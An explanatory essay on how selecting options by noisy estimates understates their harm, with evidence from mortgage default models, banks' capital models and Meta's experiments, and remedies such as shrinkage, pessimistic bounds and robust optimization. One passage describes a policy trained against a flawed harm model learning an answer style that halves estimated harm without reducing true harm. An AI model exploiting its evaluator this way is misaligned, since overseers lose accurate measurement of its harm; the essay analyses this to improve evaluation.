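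Real market returns tend to have heavier tails than a normal distribution. El Karoui therefore also studied *elliptical* models, in which a random factor multiplies the movements of all assets on the same day, making some days calm and others volatile. The volatile days dominate the estimate, so the effective sample is smaller than n. In an extreme case, suppose prices barely move on half of the 250 days and move √2 times as much as before on the other half. The true variance stays the same, but only 125 days contribute meaningfully to the estimate, and the factor falls from 0.6 to 1 − 100/125 = 0.2. El Karoui finds that elliptical models in general produce a larger underestimate than normal returns do. Standard uses of the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data, generally fail to measure the bias correctly when p is a sizeable fraction of n.

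### Mortgage defaults

A shortage of data cannot explain why mortgage models failed before the 2008 financial crisis. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a default model to 267,511 US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued from 1997 to 2000. The model had fewer than 20 coefficients, so the ratio p/n was below 0.0001, compared with 0.4 for the portfolio. Its inputs included the borrower's credit score, the loan size relative to the home's value, the interest rate, the loan type, and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then used the same coefficients to predict what share of later loans would default within two years.

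| Year of loan | Predicted default rate (%) | Actual default rate (%) | Underestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 25.5 |

The loans of 2006 looked safer than those of 2001 when judged by the model's inputs. The average credit score, for example, had risen from 611 to 636, but the actual default rate had doubled.

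Rajan and colleagues blame *securitization*, in which lenders turn loans into securities and sell them to investors. Lenders securitized about 30 percent of subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to find out whether the borrower might soon lose a job, or whether an appraiser inflated the value of the home. Investors cannot verify such "soft" information, so they pay only for the characteristics the lender reports. A lender that plans to sell the loan therefore has little reason to collect anything else. In the published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) add that lenders had an incentive to issue loans that rated high on reported characteristics even if unreported ones suggested a weaker borrower.

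For example, suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 5 percent chance of default and the other 20 have a 40 percent chance. A lender that interviews everyone and rejects the 20 has a default rate of 5 percent, and a model fitted to its loans predicts 5 percent for that score. If the lender stops interviewing and lends to all 100, the default rate rises to 12 percent, but the model still predicts 5 percent. More data from the earlier years would not help, because the model's predictions were correct for those years. A harm model that relies on trigger words can fail in the same way.

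Two findings support this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50 percent in 2006, which suggests that lenders increasingly ignored everything else. As a control, the team used only earlier loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still limited. The average error was about one percentage point in each year and was not statistically significant.

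They also compared borrowers with little documentation, for whom soft information matters more, with borrowers who had fully documented their finances. Both groups mostly lived in the same areas and so faced similar changes in house prices. Even with a model refitted each year on all earlier loans, the underestimate for 2006 was 20.1 points for the first group and 9.8 for the second. But in 2001 and 2002 the two groups' errors were nearly the same, so this comparison supports the explanation only for later loans.

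Falling house prices are an obvious alternative. Rajan and colleagues tested it by giving the model information that no forecaster could have had, the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan. For loans from 2001 to 2004 this made little difference, as one would expect, because national house prices did not fall during the two years after those loans. For later loans it mattered a great deal:

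| Underestimate (percentage points) | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted on all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted model with future house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting removed about 10 points of the error for 2006, whatever its cause, and house prices removed another 9.

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) find the securitization explanation unsatisfying. Using data on millions of mortgages issued from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders had kept, they fitted models to loans from one period and tested them on loans from another. Accuracy dropped quickly for both logistic regression, the standard method, and machine-learning models. It also dropped for loans issued after 2008, when private securitization had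 almost disappeared.

Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures of loan default models to changed economic conditions. Borrowers typically default after something goes wrong, such as a loss of income or a fall in the value of their home. A model that uses only information from the time of the loan depends on borrowers with the same credit score and loan size having similar experiences later. Using household survey data, they find that this relationship changes from year to year. Fitting the models to a mix of good and bad years made logistic regression more stable but did little for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

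Their results show that default models can fail without private securitization, but not that private securitization was harmless between 2001 and 2006. After 2008, lenders still sold many mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, so the absence of private securitization did not mean that lenders bore the risk themselves. Models can also err in either direction. A model fitted during a housing slump may overestimate defaults in the recovery, whereas the subprime model's average error was in the same direction six years in a row.

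Comparing loans that lenders sold with loans they kept gives mixed support to the incentive explanation. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that privately securitized adjustable-rate mortgages to borrowers with good credit became delinquent at a 30 percent higher rate than those that were not privately securitized. Among subprime loans, however, the securitized ones had lower default rates in the baseline estimates. This may be partly because loans that default within weeks stay with the lender, since nobody will buy them.

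On balance, house prices explain more of the error in the 2006 loans than any other cause these studies measured. They cannot explain the errors of 2001 to 2004. Incentives plausibly explain part of those errors and part of the remaining error in 2005 and 2006. Under either explanation, the relationship between the inputs and default changed after the period the researchers used for fitting. Selection on noise, which causes the portfolio result, contributes almost nothing to the errors in these loans.

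### Banks' internal models

In 2007, the international Basel II rules took effect in Germany and let banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirement, the minimum share of their lending that they must fund with shareholders' money. The lower the probability of default a bank's model assigns to a borrower, the less capital the bank needs. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared these probabilities with actual defaults on large corporate loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 used their own models.

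Those 45 banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. They also reported default probabilities for the portfolios still awaiting approval, where the estimates had no effect on capital. The average estimate for those portfolios was 2.6 percent, and the actual default rate was 2.2 percent. For the portfolios where the estimates did determine capital, the average estimate was 1.8 percent and the actual default rate was 2.6 percent.

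When two banks lent to the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default was 22 to 29 percent lower if it affected the bank's capital requirement, so differences between the companies in the two kinds of portfolio do not explain the gap. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities for the same company. The approved models were still slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers by risk, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem. By a rough calculation, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 percent, if the requirements had been based on actual default rates.

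Banks' estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system. Supervisors would probably have noticed if banks had simply lowered them. But banks underestimated the risk of loans issued in the year after the reform by more than that of loans issued in the year before. The difference was 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about one point in 2010. Behn and colleagues found no such difference for loans outside the new system. They suggest that banks may have left unfavorable soft information out of the models' inputs, much as mortgage lenders neglected it.

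Colliard (2015) describes risk models as a strategic variable for banks, because investors and regulators rely on the models' output. If a bank tries several defensible models and adopts the one that requires the least capital, the optimizer's curse applies to the choice of model.

Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by estimated default probability. In the lowest group, the average estimate was 0.06 percent and the actual default rate was 0.53 percent, almost nine times as high. In the highest group, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Behn and colleagues point out that banks gain most from underreporting at the low end, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Noise probably also contributes to the gap in the lowest group, because sorting by a noisy estimate fills that group with loans whose risk the models happened to underestimate,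 even if the banks are honest. However, noise alone would make the estimates in the highest group too high, and these were too low as well.

Behn and colleagues also consider a winner's curse among lenders. If several banks assess the same company, the one with the most optimistic model may win its business, and the records will include only that bank's estimate. They cannot rule out this selection on noise, which would involve no intent to mislead. But a bank that sincerely considered a borrower unusually safe should have been willing to lend at a low rate. For the smaller set of loans whose interest rates the team could reconstruct, banks charged an average of 8.8 percent where their estimates determined their capital requirements and 7.9 percent where they did not. Rates on the first group were also higher when the team compared loans to the same company in the same year, which suggests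 that the banks knew these loans were riskier than their models indicated.

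## Does shrinking the estimates toward an average remove the error?

Shrinking each estimate by the right amount and choosing the policy by the shrunken estimates removes the average gap between estimated and true harm, if the developer knows how much harm varies between policies and how noisy the estimates are. If the developer is wrong about either, some of the gap usually remains.

### The posterior mean

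Suppose the true harms of the available policies follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. (The letter τ no longer stands for the penalty on moving away from the original model.) This distribution is the *prior*: it describes what the developer knows about a policy before evaluating it. The estimate ĉ equals the true harm c plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of c, given the estimate, is proportional to

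> exp( −(c − m)²/(2τ²) − (ĉ − c)²/(2σ²) )

The exponent is quadratic in c, so this distribution is also normal, and its mean lies where the exponent is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (c − m)/τ² = (ĉ − c)/σ². Solving for c gives the *posterior mean*, written c̃:

> c̃ = m + w(ĉ − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between policies. In the earlier example of 20 policies, m was 5 and both τ and σ were 1, so w is 0.5. The lowest estimate averaged 2.4, and shrinking it gives 3.7, which equals the average true harm of the selected policy.

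*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this is no coincidence. Let s be the policy with the lowest posterior mean.

1. Once the developer has all the estimates, s and c̃(s) are fixed.
2. By definition, c̃(s) is the average of c(s) given those estimates. The average of c(s) − c̃(s), given the estimates, is therefore zero.
3. This is true whatever the estimates are, so the overall average is zero too.

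Choosing the policy s with the lowest posterior mean also does at least as well, on average, as any other rule based on the same estimates. If another rule picks policy j, the difference in average true harm, E[c(s)] − E[c(j)], equals E[c̃(s) − c̃(j)], where c̃ is the posterior mean. This difference cannot be positive because c̃(s) is never greater than c̃(j).

The adjusted estimates don't have the same problem as the raw ones, though a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that they could, since they are still estimates. The proof works because a posterior mean is right on average for given estimates, which the developer knows when choosing, whereas a raw estimate is right on average for a given true harm, which the developer doesn't know. However, posterior means are biased for individual policies. In the 20-policy example, a policy with a true harm of 3 gets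 a posterior mean of 4 on average, and one with a true harm of 7 gets 6.

The proof also covers approval under a limit. When the developer approved every policy with a raw estimate of at most 4, 24 percent of policies passed, and their true harm averaged 4.08. If the same limit applies to the posterior mean instead, a policy needs a raw estimate of at most 3. Then 8 percent pass, and their posterior means and true harms both average 3.7. About a third of them still have a true harm above 4, so a developer who wants fewer such cases needs a pessimistic bound.

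### When shrinkage changes the choice

Suppose the prior again has mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Policy A has an estimated harm of 2, but the evaluation was rough, with a noise standard deviation of 2. Policy B has an estimated harm of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The weights are 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for A and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for B, so the posterior means are

> A: 5 + 0.2 × (2 − 5) = 4.4
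>
> B: 5 + 0.8 × (3 − 5) = 3.4

The developer should choose B, although A looked safer. Given both estimates, the chance that A is truly safer is only about 16 percent. A would need an estimate below −3 to be the better choice.

If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for both policies, both weights would be 0.5 and the posterior means would be 3.5 for A and 4 for B, so A would still have the lower estimated risk. With equal noise and a common prior, shrinkage corrects the estimates without changing their order.

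Unequal noise can lead to much worse choices in a larger search. Suppose ten of the 20 policies had evaluations as noisy as A's and the other ten had evaluations as precise as B's. The lowest raw estimate in the noisy group averages 1.6, but that policy's true harm averages 4.3. In the precise group, the lowest estimate averages 3.3 and that policy's true harm averages 3.6. A developer who ranks all 20 by their raw estimates will usually pick from the noisy group and end up with the more harmful policy.

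### Learning the prior from the options

Developers rarely know m and τ in advance. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate them from the options. The average of the estimates serves as m. Since the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², subtracting the noise variance σ² leaves an estimate of τ².

This estimate is rough when there are only a few options. For 20 policies whose estimates have a true variance of 2, the sample variance typically falls between about 1.35 and 2.65. If σ is 1, the developer could easily get a weight anywhere from 0.26 to 0.62, when the correct weight is 0.5.

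*Hierarchical Bayes* methods account for this uncertainty by giving m and τ their own prior distributions and averaging over their plausible values. Smith and Winkler used such a model for choices among many options. Rogard, Gelman and Lu, in a 2007 paper, independently used one for long series of two-way decisions. In Smith and Winkler's version, each estimate shrinks toward a compromise between a general prior mean and the average of the current estimates.

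Neither method can detect an error that all the estimates share. If a harm model scores all 20 policies one point too low, empirical Bayes shrinks the estimates toward 4 instead of 5, and the selected policy's estimated harm is still one point too low. A prior mean of 5 from an independent source would halve this error.

For investment portfolios, the noisy estimates are the entries of the covariance matrix Σ̂. The economists Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf developed a method that averages Σ̂ with a simple matrix in which all assets have the same variance v and none move together:

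> shrunken matrix = w Σ̂ + (1 − w) v I, with w = a²/(a² + b²)

Here I is the identity matrix, a² measures how far the true matrix is from the simple one, and b² measures the noise in Σ̂. The weight has the same form as before, and the method estimates a² and b² from the data. In the earlier example of 100 independent assets with equal variances, a² is zero, so the best weight is also zero and the investor divides the money equally, which is the safest portfolio available. In general, this weight minimizes the error of the whole matrix, not the error in the chosen portfolio's risk. It should reduce the underestimate but is not guaranteed to remove it.

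### Evidence from product experiments at Meta

Meta tests product changes on random groups of users and launches those whose measured improvement in a metric such as revenue is large enough. This selection makes the measured benefits of the launched changes too high on average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) compares three estimates of each benefit: the raw result, ordinary empirical Bayes with the same prior for every experiment, and the paper's own hybrid method.

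The hybrid method starts from a common prior variance τ², estimated from past experiments, and adjusts it for each new experiment. If x is the raw result's distance from the prior mean, the method uses a prior variance of (x² + τ²)/4. With τ = σ = 1, the ordinary weight is 0.5 for every result, while the hybrid weight is 0.33 at x = 1, 0.71 at x = 3 and 0.96 at x = 10. The method therefore shrinks small effects strongly and leaves very large ones almost unchanged.

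In simulations with a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias among selected experiments however strict the selection was, as the proof predicts. Mudd and colleagues then broke its assumptions in three ways:

- When the true average effect was well above the assumed zero, ordinary shrinkage pulled the estimates down too far. The hybrid method did better there, but worse when the assumed average was nearly right.
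- When true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage was less accurate than the raw results. The hybrid method beat the raw results at every tail weight tested.
- When selection used two correlated metrics but the analysis used only one, ordinary shrinkage again overcorrected. The hybrid method had less bias, but a larger mean squared error.

The team tested the methods on real data from 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The raw results differed from the repeat results by an average of 0.128 percentage points. Ordinary shrinkage cut this to 0.112 and the hybrid method to 0.101, reductions of 12 and 21 percent. The repeat results are noisy too, so no method could have brought the difference to zero. The 90 percent intervals were about right even without shrinkage. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) reported that these intervals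 contained the repeat result 92 percent of the time for the raw method and 91 percent for the other two.

This is good evidence that shrinkage makes estimates more accurate in practice. It is weaker evidence that shrinkage removes the bias from selection, because an average absolute error doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Randomized experiments also suit the method unusually well because they have three things a harm model may lack: raw estimates that are close to unbiased, measurable noise, and, in Meta's case, many past results from which to learn a prior.

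Mudd and colleagues also explain that a correct prior is not enough if a company tests one change repeatedly and analyses only the successful tests, because it must also model that selection. The posterior mean needs no further correction if the company tests many different changes once each and launches the best. If the developer in the 20-policy example evaluates each policy five times, keeps only the lowest estimate for each and shrinks it as if it were the only one, the resulting estimates are 0.6 too low on average, even before the developer chooses between policies. Using all five estimates would avoid this.

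### When the assumptions are wrong

The table uses the 20-policy example to show how much of the gap remains if the developer makes a mistake. In every row, the true values of m, τ and σ are still 5, 1 and 1, and the selected policy's true harm averages 3.7.

| What the developer assumes | Weight | Estimated harm | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Correct prior and noise | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0 |
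| Prior mean of 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Prior mean of 6 | 0.5 | 4.2 | −0.5 |
| Prior standard deviation of 2 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Noise of 0.5, correct prior | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Noise of 0.5, prior spread learned from the estimates | 0.88 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Underestimating the noise is especially harmful with empirical Bayes, because the method attributes the unexplained variation to real differences between policies and so shrinks the estimates even less than it would with the correct prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people's priors are generally too wide because they reflect ignorance, so some of the optimizer's curse tends to remain.

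If the errors are heavy-tailed, the developer needs a different formula. In the earlier example, where policies have a true harm of either 1 or 3 and the noise follows a Student's t distribution, the posterior mean is 1.2 for a score of 0, 1.7 for a score of −9 and almost 2 for a score of −99. Below a certain score, an even lower one is a sign of a faulty estimate, so between two policies in that range the developer should prefer the one with the higher score. The proof still holds because it doesn't require normal noise, but the developer has to know the shape of the tail.

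Meta's hybrid method would instead leave the score of −99 nearly unchanged. That makes sense for Meta's experiments, where each result averages over hundreds of units. The averaging makes the noise roughly normal, so an extreme result probably reflects a real effect. But the method would be risky for a harm model that sometimes makes extreme errors.

Shrinkage can mislead for unfamiliar options because the prior describes options the developer has already seen. A prior based on chatbots that answer in prose may be far too favorable for one that writes and runs code. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows how shrinkage can even create the gap. Most machine-learning models use some form of *regularization*, which shrinks their coefficients toward zero unless the data clearly support larger values.

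In one of the paper's examples, restated in terms of harm, the harm of an answer depends on how risky the prompt is and is the same for two styles of answer. Almost all the training data are in the first style, so the model can't separate the effect of the prompt alone from the effect of the prompt combined with that style. Regularization splits the effect equally between the two. The model then predicts the correct harm for the first style but only half of it for the second. A policy trained against this model would answer risky prompts in the second style, which halves the estimated harm without changing the true harm. Refitting the model on fresh data of the same kind gives nearly the same error.

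The paper also simulates a program that assigns refugees to cities, built so that no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A standard model-based analysis still estimated a gain of around 60 percent, in line with the 22 to 75 percent reported in studies of real refugee data. The target of shrinkage therefore matters as much as its strength, since pulling an uncertain harm estimate toward zero assumes that whatever the developer knows least about is safe.

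Rare, severe harms may not appear in the data. Suppose each of 20 policies causes a disaster once in a million answers, and the developer checks 2,000 answers from each. There is a 96 percent chance that none of the 40,000 answers causes a disaster. Empirical Bayes would then estimate a rate of zero for every policy. A prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely would give an estimate of one in 2,002, about 500 times too high. The estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, which the data provide no way to choose.

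### Does a usable prior exist?

Some critics doubt that people can construct a meaningful prior for the decisions where they most need one. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for organizations with plenty of data on their past predictions and the actual results. But most charitable programs have never been rigorously evaluated, and many causes are new. The essay calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for answering a hard problem with a neat solution that requires something people don't usually have.

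People often respond to ignorance by treating all possibilities as equally likely. The essay argues that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution" and that this approach sometimes works and sometimes fails badly. If a friend is waiting one block away, either left or right, assuming a 50 percent chance of each leads at worst to a short walk. But suppose a vitamin is beneficial at a tested dose and a planner wants to give people three times as much. Assuming that the extra benefit is equally likely to be more or less than proportional could be dangerous, and the planner would do better to consult experts.

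Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had proposed using intuition as the prior. He argued that the brain draws on far more relevant experience than anyone can write down, and that a formal prior that omits most of it can be less accurate. The essay also recommends taking intuitions seriously, but describes this as ordinary critical thinking rather than a Bayesian calculation. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because an intuition has no known error rate, so nobody can say how much of the gap it removes.

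Another reply is that a developer who refuses to choose a prior still acts on one. Taking raw estimates at face value gives the same result as a completely flat prior, under which a harm of 500 per 1,000 answers is as plausible in advance as a harm of 5. This is a strong argument against using raw estimates, but the essay doesn't recommend them. It suggests favoring options that look good under several different models, and testing those models where results come quickly. That can help if the models have different errors. However, keeping only the options that look good under several models is also selection, so their estimates will still tend to be too favorable.

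Often the developer doesn't need an exact prior to make the choice. In the example of policies A and B, B has the lower posterior mean whenever

> m > 3 + (τ² + 0.25)/3.75

People who disagree about the prior should all choose B if they accept that τ is at most 2 and that the average harm m is at least 4.5, but they may still disagree about how harmful B is. For m from 4.5 to 6 and τ from 0.5 to 2, B's posterior mean ranges from 3.1 to 4.5. If the limit were 4, whether the developer may release B would depend on the prior.

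## When should a decision rest on a pessimistic bound?

A pessimistic bound makes sense when harm must stay below a limit, or when underestimating harm is worse than overestimating it by the same amount. If losses rise in proportion to harm and the developer trusts the prior, the option with the lowest posterior mean harm is the best choice, and choosing by a bound instead makes outcomes worse on average.

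A *pessimistic bound* on harm adds a margin to the estimate:

> bound = estimated harm + k × uncertainty

The uncertainty is usually a standard deviation, and k sets the degree of caution. If errors are normally distributed and k is 1.64, the bound for an option fixed in advance exceeds its true harm 95 percent of the time.

Shrinkage can raise or lower an estimate and is meant to make it right on average. With normal errors, true harm still exceeds the posterior mean half the time. A pessimistic bound only raises the estimate, and is deliberately too high on average. A developer can combine the two by starting from the posterior mean and adding a margin based on the posterior standard deviation.

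### Hard limits and lopsided losses

Take a limit of 4 and two options, C and D, whose true harms have normal posterior distributions:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that true harm exceeds 4 | 31% | 2% |
| Bound with k = 1.64 | 5.14 | 3.96 |

A developer who only wants to minimize average harm should choose C, where it is 0.3 lower. But if exceeding the limit brings a fixed extra loss F, such as a fine or a forced recall, the expected losses are 3.5 + 0.31F for C and 3.8 + 0.02F for D. D is then better if F is more than about 1.05 units of harm.

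How lopsided the losses are also determines how large k should be. A bank that holds a reserve against future losses might pay a for each unit of shortfall and b for each unit of excess. Raising the reserve slightly saves a per unit if the true loss is higher and costs b per unit if it is lower. The expected saving and expected cost balance when the chance that the reserve covers the true loss is a/(a + b). If shortfalls cost 19 times as much as excesses, this chance is 95 percent and k is 1.64. If they cost the same, k is zero.

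### Selection makes bounds too low as well

A 95 percent bound no longer has a 95 percent chance of holding when the developer uses it to choose among options. With 20 equally harmful options and independent errors, the lowest bound falls below the true harm if any of the 20 does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. On average, the lowest bound is 0.22σ below the true harm, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors.

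The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of error equally among the options. If the total is 5 percent and there are 20 options, each bound may fail only 0.25 percent of the time, which raises k from 1.64 to 2.81. The chance that any of the bounds fails is then at most 5 percent, even if the errors are correlated. For 1,000 options, k would be 3.89.

The worst case is again when all the policies are equally harmful. In the earlier example of 20 policies whose true harms vary, the uncorrected bound on the selected policy is too low about a third of the time.

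Bounds based on a correct posterior distribution need no correction because, like posterior means, they already account for the estimates used to make the choice. The Bonferroni correction needs no prior, but the developer has to count every option that the search could have selected. Counting them is easy for 20 finished policies and much harder for a training run that adjusts billions of weights.

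### Why pessimism helps with a fixed dataset

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on past records, such as hospital data or logs of human driving, without trying new actions. These records often contain many examples of some actions and few of others. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) points out that an ordinary algorithm may choose an action only because it has rarely been tried, since a small sample can easily produce an extreme average.

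A pessimistic bound limits this problem. Let u(i) be a margin of error such that, for every option i, the estimate ĉ(i) is within u(i) of the true harm c(i). Let s be the option with the lowest bound ĉ + u, and b the truly safest option. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short proof for rewards, which runs as follows for harm:

1. The bound for s is valid, so c(s) ≤ ĉ(s) + u(s).
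2. Option s has the lowest bound, so ĉ(s) + u(s) ≤ ĉ(b) + u(b).
3. The estimate for b is too high by at most u(b), so ĉ(b) + u(b) ≤ c(b) + 2u(b).

The regret c(s) − c(b) is therefore at most 2u(b). This bound depends only on how well the data cover the safest option, b. If s is instead the option with the lowest raw estimate, the same reasoning gives a bound of u(b) + u(s), and u(s) can be very large. The proof also works with any other option in place of b, so good data on a nearly optimal option are enough to keep the regret small.

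The proof needs a valid bound in its first step. Noise influences which option is s, so the bound must hold for all options at once, as it does after a Bonferroni correction.

For example, one policy might have a true harm of 3 and 400 test results, while 19 others each have a true harm of 5 and one result. If the noise in each result has a standard deviation of 1, one of the worse policies has the lowest raw average 35 percent of the time. With k = 2.81, one of them has the lowest pessimistic bound about three times in 100,000.

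Jin and colleagues extend the argument to decisions over many time steps. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. In each situation, it estimates each action's immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts a margin of error, and picks the action with the highest result. Total regret is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. If the data cover that path well, and rewards and transitions follow a linear model, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes.

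A pessimistic method's guarantee is weaker when the data rarely include the situations and actions that the best policy reaches. In the more detailed bound that *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews, each situation and action contributes in proportion to how often the best policy reaches it, divided by the square root of how often it appears in the data. If the best policy always takes an action that makes up only 1 percent of the data, that action contributes ten times as much as it would if it made up all of the data.

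Jin and colleagues prove that their margin is valid for the linear model. For other models, *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the remaining problem is to find a margin that is valid but small enough to be useful. Developers who train neural networks often use the disagreement within an ensemble, or put bounds on a cost critic, without proving that the margin holds everywhere. The theory also assumes that the data come from the environment where the policy will act, so it gives no protection against a change like the one that made mortgage models fail, or against harm that the labels leave out.

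### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao and colleagues challenge the claim that pessimism is optimal for offline learning. They compare three rules for choosing among options with different numbers of past observations. A pessimist picks the option with the lowest upper bound on harm, a greedy developer picks the one with the lowest estimate, and an optimist picks the one with the lowest lower bound. All three rules achieve the smallest possible worst-case regret, up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, the least-tested option matters most, and no rule can make up for the missing data.

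The rules do behave differently on particular problems. If the well-tested options include a good one, the pessimistic rule finds it. If they are all bad, the pessimistic rule still picks one of them, while the optimistic rule picks a less-tested option and does better. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every problem.

They nevertheless find a reason to prefer pessimism when there are many options. If a random subset of the options is well tested, pessimism has a better regret guarantee than optimism unless that subset consists of exactly the worst options. The chance of that exception is one half when one of two options is well tested, and one in 184,756 when ten of 20 are. In simulations that measured actual regret, the share of problems on which pessimism did best also approached 100 percent as the number of options grew.

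In practice, testing is rarely random. Pessimism has a further advantage when a company mainly tests promising options, but it fails when the company's records cover only an outdated, harmful product. A developer with a correct prior can rely on posterior means, so the case for pessimism is strongest when there is no trustworthy prior but plenty of data on at least one good option.

### Guarding against a set of distributions

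A developer can also be cautious about the whole distribution of outcomes instead of adding a margin to each estimate. *Distributionally robust optimization* considers a set 𝒫 of plausible distributions and chooses the decision x whose average harm is lowest under the worst of them:

> minimize over x the largest value of E_P[harm(x)] for P in 𝒫

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A related method, robust optimization, optimizes for the worst single outcome regardless of how likely it is, which can make its decisions far too conservative.

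For one common choice of 𝒫, the method reduces to the rule "estimate plus k times uncertainty". Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, start with n observations of equal weight and let an imaginary opponent change the weights by a limited amount ρ. To raise the average as much as possible, the opponent increases each observation's weight in proportion to how far it lies above the mean, and lowers the others in the same way. If the harms vary enough, the result is

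> worst-case average = sample average + √(2ρ) × √(variance / n)

Here √(variance / n) is the standard error and √(2ρ) is k, so k = 1.64 corresponds to ρ = 1.35. If 40 of 400 test answers are harmful, the estimated rate is 10 percent and the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The worst-case rate is then about 12.5 percent, or 50 harmful answers out of 400.

An opponent who can only change the weights cannot add a kind of harm that never occurred in the sample. If none of the 400 answers is harmful, the worst-case rate is zero, however large ρ is. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recommend a different set, which contains every distribution within a certain *Wasserstein distance* ε of the data. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, as if they were piles of earth, and the opponent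 may move some of the earth to places where the data have none. The worst-case average is then at most

> sample average + ε × L

where L is the fastest rate at which harm can change as the circumstances change.

If the set of distributions contains the true one, the true average harm of the chosen decision cannot exceed its worst-case average over the set. This guarantee covers all decisions at once, so it still holds after one is selected, without a Bonferroni correction. Kuhn and colleagues say such decisions "under-promise and over-deliver".

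It is hard to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution without making the bound useless. If a slight rewording of a prompt can turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one, L is enormous. When many variables matter, the required ε also shrinks very slowly as data is added. In m dimensions, the distance between the data and the true distribution falls roughly as N^(−1/m), where N is the number of observations, so with ten variables, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as much data.

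Tests show that the guarantee can fail. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) applied the method to a stock-ordering problem and found that the true cost was still higher on average than predicted. The gap was smaller when the set of distributions could change with the decision, but this required more computation. This matters for trained policies because a new policy changes which answers and situations occur.

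A smaller set can be justified if the developer tolerates occasional underestimates. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) considers methods that make the chance of an underestimate fall at a chosen exponential rate as the data grow. Among these, distributionally robust optimization with a set based on relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) adds the least caution. The chosen rate directly determines the set's size, so the set need not contain the true distribution with any particular probability.

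### How wrong can the estimate be?

Ben-Haim, whose lecture notes contain the short proof of the optimizer's curse, proposes an approach called *info-gap* that starts from the limit. It asks how large an error in the estimate the developer could tolerate before harm exceeds the limit. In Ben-Haim's simplest version, adapted to harm, the answer is

> robustness = (limit − estimated harm) / uncertainty

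With a limit of 4, C has a robustness of 0.5 and D has one of 2, so D is preferable. An option's robustness is at least k exactly when its pessimistic bound with multiplier k meets the limit. The developer therefore gets the same answer as from a bound without having to choose k in advance.

The preferred option can change with the limit. If the limit were 3.7, C, the uncertain option, would have a 58 percent chance of meeting it, and D, the well-understood one, only 16 percent. C is more likely than D to meet any limit below about 3.83.

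Info-gap needs little information about probabilities. If the true harms are normally distributed around the estimates, ranking options by robustness also ranks them by their chance of meeting the limit, even if all the uncertainties are wrong by the same factor. If the standard deviations of C and D were three times as large as stated, their chances of meeting the limit would be 57 and 75 percent instead of 69 and 98, but D would still rank above C.

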